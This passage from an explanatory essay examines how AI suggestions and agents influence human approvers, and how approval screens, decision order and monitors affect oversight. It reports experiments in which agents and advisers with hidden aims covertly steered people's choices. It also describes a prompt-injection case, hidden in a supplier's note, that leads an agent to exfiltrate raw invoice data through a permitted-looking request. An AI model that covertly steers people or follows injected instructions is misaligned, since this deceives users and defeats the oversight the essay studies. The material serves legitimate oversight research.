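After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced these participants as much as the others, according to RedUSERS. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, although they no longer had access to it. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

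The contrast between those two figures is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because analysts who justify a method normally give the reasons for it and leave out who suggested them. Participants who found the agent's argument convincing would repeat it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. The estate agents are a clearer case of people misjudging what influenced them. They largely denied that the listing price had affected them and credited their professional judgement, while the students admitted that the price had influenced them.

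Participants' explanations are a problem for auditors even if every participant was honestly persuaded, because a reason that came from the agent looks the same in the file as one the analyst worked out alone. If an office requires a written justification for each approval, its staff may therefore sign justifications that repeat the agent's arguments.

### Leans that nobody assigned

The hidden instruction is the trial's main limitation. An ordinary coding agent isn't secretly told to argue for one side of a methodological choice, and it might present the case for both without being asked. It can still have strong preferences. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. The trial can't show how hard an uninstructed agent would argue for those options or how often people would follow it.

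A lean can also come from the way a user describes the task. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers about an exposure and a disease but changed what the exposure was supposed to be. Agents reached a given conclusion at rates that differed by 88 points, depending on whether the description fitted prior beliefs or went against them. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt gave the goal as estimating the total causal effect, and to 54 when it also identified which measurements came after the exposure. Users who know what analysis they want can therefore weaken an agent's lean by saying so, but many participants in the judgement-calls trial had no stated view.

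It is also unclear how far the result generalises. The trial had 50 participants and a single task, which used synthetic data and had no consequences for any real farm. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have shaped it, though that could hardly produce a 72-point effect. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected participants, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

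### Was following the agent a mistake?

The earlier table of right and wrong suggestions does not cover these decisions, because both options were defensible. A participant who followed the agent was neither over-relying on a wrong suggestion nor accepting the only right one.

Where the options do differ in quality, the same kind of steering produces errors. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Participants rated four options for each of several everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios,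 86.8% of participants called the adviser with only the hidden aim helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the one that also used established influence tactics. Asking approvers whether a system helped them is therefore a poor way to detect steering.

The judgement-calls trial offers some evidence that people did better with the agent. Another 11 people did the analysis without it. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Those percentages correspond to about six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But RedUSERS reports that the 11 had chosen to work without the agent and that Anthropic doesn't consider the groups directly comparable. People who turn down an agent may differ from the rest in skill or motivation, so the figures don't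 measure how many errors it prevented.

The comparison makes it hard to dismiss the participants as careless. If the agent's code was sound, relying on it for code was sensible, and an analyst with no view on how to weight farms might reasonably accept its suggestion on that too. When two options are equally good, following the agent saves time without making the result worse.

That defence is weaker for the analysis as a whole. Whether large farms should count for more depends partly on what the cooperative wants from the service, so the agent can't settle it through coding skill alone. A board would expect its analyst either to think such a choice through or to warn that the recommendation depends on it. If the agent does neither, the board may close or expand the service because of an argument that the agent could have made just as well for the other side.

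Analysts can give that warning without first deciding which option is better. Four choices between two options make 16 combinations, and an agent could run them all and report how many clear the threshold. Turner recommends something similar. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for each side or ask for the person's view first.

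### When the recommendation becomes the safe choice

Participants in the trial could disagree with the agent without fear of an audit, but a judge who releases a defendant against a program's advice can expect criticism if the defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a recommendation provides information, but the person who decides also suffers an extra loss if they go against it and are wrong.

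Applied to the benefits office, their model can be simplified to a choice between suspending a payment and continuing it. Let *p* be the officer's estimate, after taking the recommendation into account, of the chance that the claimant isn't entitled to the money. Let *w* be the loss from a wrongful suspension and *o* the loss from a wrongful payment. Suspending has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *w*, and continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *o*. The officer should therefore suspend only if *p* is above *w* / (*w* + *o*). If a wrongful suspension is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold is 75%.

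Suppose the software recommends suspension, and an officer who wrongly pays against its advice suffers an extra personal loss *b*. The threshold for suspending falls to *w* / (*w* + *o* + *b*). With *w* = 3, *o* = 1 and *b* = 2, it drops from 75% to 50%. An officer who puts the chance at 60% would then suspend the payment, although paying is better by the office's own weighting of the two mistakes. If the software recommends payment and a mistaken suspension carries the same extra loss, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83%.

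As a result, decisions reflect less of what only the person knows. The officer may remember a phone call that makes the deposits look innocent and lowers the estimate from 80% to 60%. That would otherwise be enough to keep the payment going, but fear of blame leads the officer to suspend it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess give two possible sources for this reluctance to go against the recommendation. It may come from institutions, through audits and backlash, or from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, with the recommendation as the reference point. Loss aversion would still affect decisions in an office that never punished anyone for disagreeing.

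They also propose changes to the software. If people are reluctant to overrule one recommendation, the system should make that recommendation less often. It could also answer "don't know" in uncertain cases, or withhold a risk score when the score is uninformative. Either response removes the pressure to agree and lets the person know that the case is borderline. Recommending suspension less often would be harder to defend in public, since the software would sometimes recommend payment instead to compensate for the officer's fear. An office could try to reduce that fear, for example by requiring written reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it.

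These results come from a model and depend on the size of the extra penalty, *b*. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright that isolated the causal effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations change how judges weigh risks. Measuring *b* in a particular office would require evidence of what happens to staff who overrule the software and are wrong.

### Formal and real authority

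The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this kind of influence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has the right to reject any proposal but knows little about the alternatives will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate puts forward, which gives the subordinate real authority while the manager keeps only the formal kind.

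In a simplified version of their model, the superior discovers the best option with probability *s*, and the subordinate discovers a good one with probability *r*. A superior who hasn't found the best option approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in (1 − *s*) × *r* of cases. If a benefits officer works out the right action independently in 20% of files, and the software has a usable proposal in 95%, the software has real authority in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of files, although the log would record every decision as the officer's.

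The model also shows why better suggestions can make people investigate less. Suppose the subordinate has a usable proposal a fraction *r* of the time, and that proposal gives the superior a fraction *k* of what the best option would give. Compared with relying on the subordinate, the superior gains 1 − *k* × *r* of the best option's value by finding it. With *k* = 0.9, this gain is 0.55 if the software has a usable proposal half the time and 0.145 if it has one 95% of the time. The officer's reward for investigating falls by almost three-quarters, while opening the second tab takes the same effort.

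This way of working makes sense only if the approver has a fair idea of *k*. A manager who has worked with a subordinate for years knows roughly where their interests differ. Participants in the judgement-calls trial had no basis for deciding which of their agent's proposals to check more closely, because its lean was set at random and hidden from them.

The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI in a November 2026 essay on the widespread belief that keeping a human in the loop is a safeguard. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) links the essay to a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, where users checked that an answer had sources but not whether the sources were up to date. Heil concludes that they were verifying within a frame the AI had already set. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a procurement director who approves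 a supplier from a ranked list but has less control over how the list was ranked.

The agent in the judgement-calls trial had no formal authority and gave advice on matters of judgement, but its credibility doesn't seem to have suffered. Its skill with code may have made its opinions on method more persuasive, although the trial didn't test this. An older expectation, by contrast, was that AI would have most influence where data are plentiful. *AI as Strategist*, a mathematical comparison of AI and human strategists, assumes that AI has trouble gaining credibility when a decision depends on judgement, and concludes that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest.

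Real authority can also shift gradually as staff get used to a system. Arthur Sidney calls this kind of shift "authority drift" in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). He argues that control requires a human to have relevant information and practical means to intervene, not just to be present.

### Several approvals informed by one model

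Organisations often add a second or third approver to important decisions. This helps if the approvers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three approvers catches 60% of wrong suggestions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given wrong suggestion 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose all three reviewers read the same model's arguments, and for a third of the wrong suggestions the argument convinces everyone. Each reviewer independently catches 90% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, since two-thirds of 90% is 60%. But about 33% of the wrong suggestions now get past all three, five times as many as before. A manager who looked only at individual catch rates would see no difference between the two teams.

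The same reasoning applies where there is no right answer. Three analysts who would each choose either option half the time without AI would all agree in 25% of cases. If they use agents with the same lean and each follows it 86% of the time, as in the trial, they would all agree in about 64% of cases. The extra agreement comes entirely from the shared lean, so it is not evidence that either option is better. 凤凰网 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could create a false consensus, which could even weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

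AI agents' analyses are more alike on some tasks than on others. Serafin Grundl compared AI agents with human economists on the same causal-inference problems, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). The two groups reached similar median estimates, and the AI systems' estimates varied substantially from run to run. Running one model several times can therefore show some of the uncertainty in an analysis. The human estimates had wider tails, meaning more extreme results. Some of those may have been errors, but others may have come from unusual assumptions that a team would want to hear about.

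Grundl also had AI models review the submissions, and every reviewer model ranked three AI systems above the human researchers. Their agreement has the same weakness as the three signatures, because models trained on similar material may share preferences about what a good analysis looks like. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues showing that following AI advice too closely can reduce the diversity of opinions and worsen group decisions. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion could give one reviewer the original file without the suggestion, or have a second agent argue for the option the first rejected.

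## Deciding before or after seeing the suggestion

Few offices can afford to have a second person read every file without the suggestion. A cheaper way to get an independent opinion is to withhold the suggestion until the approver has read the file. The benefits office could arrange the officer's work in four orders.

| Order | Steps | Is there a record of what the officer thought beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
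| Suggestion first | The file and the suggestion appear together, and the officer decides | No |
| Own judgement first | The officer reads the file and enters an action, then sees the suggestion and keeps or changes the action | Yes |
| Suggestion on request | The officer reads the file and can press a button to see the suggestion | Only if they never press it |
| Suggestion after a delay | The officer reads the file, the suggestion appears after, say, 30 seconds, and the officer decides | No |

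Psychologists call the second order a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, participants also reported their confidence before and after the advice. They had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read the advice.

The order matters because people anchor on the first answer they consider. An officer who sees "Suspend payment" first may read the bank statement only to check that nothing rules it out. An officer who decides first anchors on their own answer instead, and may dismiss a better suggestion. Whether deciding first improves decisions depends on how often the officer and the AI are each right, and on whether a disagreement makes the officer look at the file again.

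### What a first judgement makes measurable

If an officer sees a suggestion to suspend and then suspends, nobody can tell whether they followed the software or would have suspended anyway. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises agreement rates, which don't show how advice changed what people did. Recording a person's judgement before they see the suggestion helps only when the two differ, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) doesn't count initial agreement as evidence of reliance.

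Suppose officers' first judgements conflict with the software's suggestion in 100 files, and a later audit finds that the software was right in 60 and the officer in 40.

| Who was right at first | Officer switches | Officer doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|
| Software (60 files) | 45 (own error corrected) | 15 (under-reliance) |
| Officer (40 files) | 20 (over-reliance) | 20 (wrong suggestion caught) |

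The officers got 35 of these files wrong. They would have got 60 wrong if they had never switched to the suggestion and 40 wrong if they had always switched, so the suggestions helped, and so did the officers' choice of when to follow them. The switching rate of 65% doesn't show either effect.

For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which is (final − first) / (suggested − first). A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice and 0.54 among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk.

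In that study's experiment, 28 pathology experts made such estimates for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI's figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier figure did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving advice this much weight isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who averages two independent and equally good estimates also gives the advice a weight of 0.5, but it becomes a problem when bad advice gets as much weight as good advice.

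People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are sure of their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. Sticking with a confident answer protects people from bad advice only if they are more often right when they feel sure.

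An office can also ask why people switched. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who changed a mammogram rating said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than themselves. The first reason suggests that they looked at the image again, but someone could switch out of trust without doing so. When the trainees changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

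### Experiments on order from 2019 to 2022

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested before it, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases in one of six randomly assigned conditions. Each prediction scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so predicting a 30% risk for a borrower who repaid the loan earned 0.91.

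| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, before seeing the algorithm's | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own prediction first, after seeing the algorithm's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Predicting first gave the best human scores in both settings, but its advantage over showing the algorithm's prediction from the start was only about 0.01. Most of the improvement over unaided people appeared before participants saw the algorithm's prediction for the case. Green and Chen attribute this to training, since participants could learn from the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases. Staff who have used a system for years may have less to learn from it.

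Predicting first also reduced a racial disparity. When participants saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, their departures from it raised the estimated risk of black defendants by 2.3 percentage points relative to white defendants, compared with 0.6 points when they predicted first. Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy in either setting.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, interface features that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to decide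 before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing identified the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. They followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time instead of 64%. But people with no AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

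Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy either, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that cognitive forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72% without it. At that error rate, the gain of 19 points on wrong suggestions and the loss of five on right ones roughly cancel out. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same gain and loss would lower overall accuracy by almost four points.

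Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with professionals in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The AI showed its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above.

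The triangle made it possible to measure anchoring, because a finding just above the cut-off is much like one just below it. Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. Those who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. They hardly ever changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's results, so most of their rise must have come from the findings themselves rather than the triangle. The triangle therefore seems to have added about 13 points when radiologists saw it first. Its effect was much smaller on findings that needed urgent care.

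The radiologists who diagnosed first largely ignored the AI. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate overall (94%, against 90% for this group and 91% for the other). On the findings with the most reliable answers, diagnosing first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, diagnosing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small for a study of 19 people, but they are in the same direction as those in the meal experiment.

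An organisation may still prefer that trade if a wrong suggestion does far more harm than a missed correction. But if it only wants as many correct answers as possible, these experiments give little reason to make people judge first when the software is much better than they are.

### What changes with language models

Later work with language models confirms that the first source people see has more influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products from their descriptions, then showed them an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in random order. Whichever source came first anchored the rating. Reviews could still change the minds of people who read the summary first, but the summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often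 underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

They had all stated an opinion before seeing either source, so a first judgement based on a short description gave them limited protection. For the benefits office, this suggests showing the officer the bank statement before the software's summary of it, and asking for a first judgement only after the officer has read the statement.

Whether starting alone helps depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents about a civic problem and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had a chatbot for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it or none of it. Those who had it from the start wrote better essays when the task lasted 10 minutes, but those who started alone did better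 when it lasted 30. In the 30-minute task, those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents. The groups barely differed in how they assessed their own critical thinking.

The result makes "judge first" a poor rule for an office that allows only a few minutes per file. But the pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time, so the approvers who most need protection from anchoring may be the ones who don't have time to judge first. However, the essay experiment didn't plant wrong suggestions, so it measured how well people reasoned, not how often they caught errors in the AI's suggestions.

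A language model can also keep arguing after the person has decided. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that most earlier research tested a single prediction, whereas a conversational system can answer objections and restate its position. This may be one reason why the veterinary radiologists rarely gave way, while the analysts in Anthropic's trial often did. Other possible reasons are that the radiologists were working in their own field and the analysts were choosing between two defensible options. A first judgement may therefore protect people less against an agent that argues than against a fixed mark such as a red triangle.

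### Delays, typed confirmation and required reasons

Designers can also slow the approver down without changing the order. A waiting time gives the approver a chance to think, though they may spend it on something else. Typed confirmation makes them copy a detail, such as the claimant's name or the amount of rent support, before the system acts. This helps prevent them from stopping payments on the wrong account, but they can copy the amount correctly without asking whether the payment should stop. Requiring a reason addresses the decision more directly, if the approver writes about the file in front of them and doesn't paste in a stock phrase.

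The content of a prompt may matter as much as the delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

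The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and the "what if" group missed the most. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. A regression that adjusted for differences between people and tasks gave the opposite result, with the assumptions group less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback. The study is therefore weak evidence that either question helps. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although the group that used it missed the most errors before the adjustment.

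These prompts took the same effort whether people went on to accept or reject the AI's work, but many real systems require extra effort only when people disagree with the AI. Green and Chen describe courts that treat the algorithm's prediction as the default and require judges to justify departing from it. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists designs that record an explicit override when the pathologist disagrees. Fogliato and colleagues mention a child-welfare hotline system in which staff need a supervisor's approval to screen out a call about a child whom the software rates as high-risk.

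A calculation shows how this favours acceptance. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *V* the value of correcting a wrong suggestion and *L* the loss from rejecting a right one. Let *r* be the extra effort of rejecting compared with accepting. Rejecting is worthwhile for the officer only if *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *r*, so *p* must exceed (*L* + *r*) / (*V* + *L*).

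If *V* and *L* are both 10 and rejecting takes no extra effort, the officer rejects any suggestion that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If rejecting requires a written reason, making *r* 4, this threshold rises to 70%. If accepting also requires an equally long reason, *r* returns to zero and the threshold to 50%. If only accepting requires one, the threshold falls to 30%. The effort of writing a reason discourages every rejection, including the correct ones, whereas the fear of blame depends on the officer being wrong. The officer also does all of the writing, while the claimant gets most of the benefit of a correction.

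This imbalance may be justified where staff reject too many good suggestions. In the earlier example, officers caught 30 of the software's 50 errors but wrongly rejected 38 right suggestions, which left 58 errors. Suppose that having to write a reason stops 25 of the wrong rejections but only 10 of the catches, because an officer who has found a real error can easily explain it. The total then falls to 43 errors. If the form stops half of each, the total is 54, still more than the 50 that would result from approving everything unread. The form may also deter an experienced officer from rejecting a suggestion that seems wrong for reasons they can't yet explain.

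There is little evidence on what happens when either accepting or rejecting a suggestion is made to take more effort. Green and Chen tested something close to this by filling in the algorithm's prediction in advance and letting participants change it. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw the prediction beside a blank form. But changing a prediction with a click takes far less effort than writing a justification. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists for written reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding, but didn't test this. A direct test would randomly assign approvers to give reasons for rejecting, for accepting, for both or for neither. It would then use cases with known answers to compare how often each group caught wrong suggestions and how often it rejected correct ones.

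### Objections to judging first

Judging first didn't take longer on average in the X-ray study, where both groups spent about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Fixed delays add a more predictable amount of time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 files adds 50 minutes to the day if the officer can't use the time.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An office would need some way to predict those cases, and could start with decisions that are hard to undo, such as stopping someone's rent money, or with less experienced staff. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from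 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers didn't change. But the study had only nine readers, and in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

Users also tend to like these designs less. Radiologists who diagnosed first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speed even though they took about as long. In the meal experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A design can therefore get low ratings and still help people catch errors, but low ratings matter if staff respond by avoiding the system.

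The people affected by a decision may see the order differently. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants answered questions about imagined consultations. Their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor assessed the case independently before looking at the AI's output, which they saw as protection against over-reliance. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust did.

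Cognitive forcing may mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler step of identifying the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the gap may depend on how hard the task is. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter prompts for people less inclined to think hard, since that group didn't like the forcing designs any less than the ordinary ones.

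Finally, approvers may enter anything as a first judgement just to reveal the suggestion. The records would then show many helpful switches and make the software look better than it is. This can be hard to detect. In the X-ray study, the forms started with every finding marked as absent and its likelihood set to 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Nobody can tell which of those estimates were deliberate and which were defaults that the radiologists had left unchanged.

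A blank form avoids that ambiguity, and an office can use files with known answers to check whether first judgements are better than guesses. It can also ask reviewers for something harder to enter without reading the file. In *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, behavioralengineer suggests that code reviewers note a likely verdict, the main risk or an open question before opening the AI's recommendation. Putting the recommendation in a collapsed panel is enough to try this. A change in how often people disagree with the AI would show that the order mattered, but the office would still have to find out which disagreements were right.

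## What the approval screen shows

No matter when the suggestion appears, an approver can check only what is on the screen or what they can look up from it. The benefits office's screen shows a confidence figure beside "Suspend payment" and puts the bank statement on a second tab, so the officer sees the confidence figure before the evidence for the suggestion. Each kind of information shown with a suggestion allows a different check.

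| What the screen shows | What the approver can check | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare description | Whether this kind of action makes sense now | A wrong file, recipient or amount |
| Exact action | Whether those details are right | Where the file's contents came from |
| Confidence figure | How closely to look, if the figure is reliable | Which part of the suggestion is wrong |
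| Explanation | Whether the stated reasons hold up | Reasons for doing something else |
| History | How the software got to this point | A link between two distant steps in a long log |
| Consequence | Whether the person wants this outcome | Mistakes in the software's account of the outcome |

Most approval prompts give little information about the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 AI agents on the market, 15 of which ask for approval while they work. By default, some ask little more than whether to allow the action. Others show the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people can't. A few explain why the action is risky, show a file before and after the change, or give a summary that expands to show more detail. Agents tend to show the most when they ask to edit files or to have a whole plan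 approved. Requests to run a single command are the most common, and they usually come with one line of text.

### Four screens for the same requests

Suppose someone asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

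In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what people need to see to catch such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them evenly among four approval screens. Each participant approved or denied 12 requests involving email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, some on their own and others only in combination with earlier steps.

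The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details of what the agent would do, and the third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the outcome. It quoted the instruction at the top, highlighted the relevant steps, and stated just above the buttons that the agent had made the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The participant had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

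| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. Adding information accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer unsafe approvals, and rearranging it accounted for the other 10. The catch rate rose from 45.0% to 75.8%, but the false rejection rate also rose, from 8.3% to 14.2%.

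The benefit of the rearrangement is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase (the 95% credible interval). They did not preregister their analysis, and they don't say whether they assigned people to screens at random.

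The evidence on speed is a little firmer. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They found the two almost equally demanding, but both much more demanding than the conventional prompt. The way the consequence screen arranged the facts seems to have saved people some of the work of connecting steps, though they still had to read the evidence.

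Rearranging the screen didn't help with the hardest requests, in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 out of 30 such requests with either screen, perhaps because a single sentence can't convey a chain that runs through several files.

The study also assumed that the statement of the consequence was correct. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used 120 violations to test the monitoring software that would have to supply this statement. It identified 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A missed violation could leave the approver with a reassuring statement, which might be worse than a log with no statement.

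### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a much higher share than most approvers would see. Suppose only 1 in 100 is unsafe, and people approve and refuse requests at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe.

| Out of 10,000 requests | Conventional prompt | Consequence screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
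| Unsafe requests approved | 55 | 24 | 31 fewer |
| Safe requests refused | 825 | 1,403 | 578 more |

With the consequence screen, participants refused 37 more of the 120 unsafe requests than with the conventional prompt, but also 7 more of the 120 benign ones. Half of the study's requests were unsafe. At that share, the consequence screen is better if approving an unsafe request does more than about a fifth as much harm as refusing a benign one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, more than 16% of requests would have to be unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, participants wrongly refuse about 19 more benign requests for each additional unsafe one they stop, so an unsafe approval would have to do more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In general, the ratio of harms has to exceed (1 − *q*) × 7 / (*q* × 37), where *q* is the share of unsafe requests.

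These results don't include reading time. The median decision took 16.9 seconds longer with the consequence screen. If the mean difference is the same, 10,000 requests would take an extra 47 hours, or about an hour and a half for each unsafe action prevented.

A ratio of 19 is easy to justify for actions such as emailing raw invoices to an outsider. Nobody can recall the invoices once they are sent, while a person who wrongly refuses to send a file can usually send it later. The same ratio is hard to justify for entries in a private calendar. An organisation could therefore keep the fullest screen for actions that send data outside or can't be undone.

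The figure of 19 is rough because it depends on a difference of seven benign approvals (110 versus 103) between two groups of 20 people. If the difference had been two, the ratio would have been about 5. People may also read less carefully when violations are rare, and facing many prompts could make this worse.

Software can do some of the blocking without taking up people's reading time. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor stop actions automatically, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 benign tasks instead of 104. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 9. The comparison is loose because executed actions and human approvals are different measures, but it supports their suggestion that software should block clear violations and people should handle the cases it can't resolve.

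### Why explanations raise acceptance

Explanations should let an approver reject a suggestion whose reasons are bad. In early experiments, people given an AI's answers and explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations worked. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI alone did better still in those experiments, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often.

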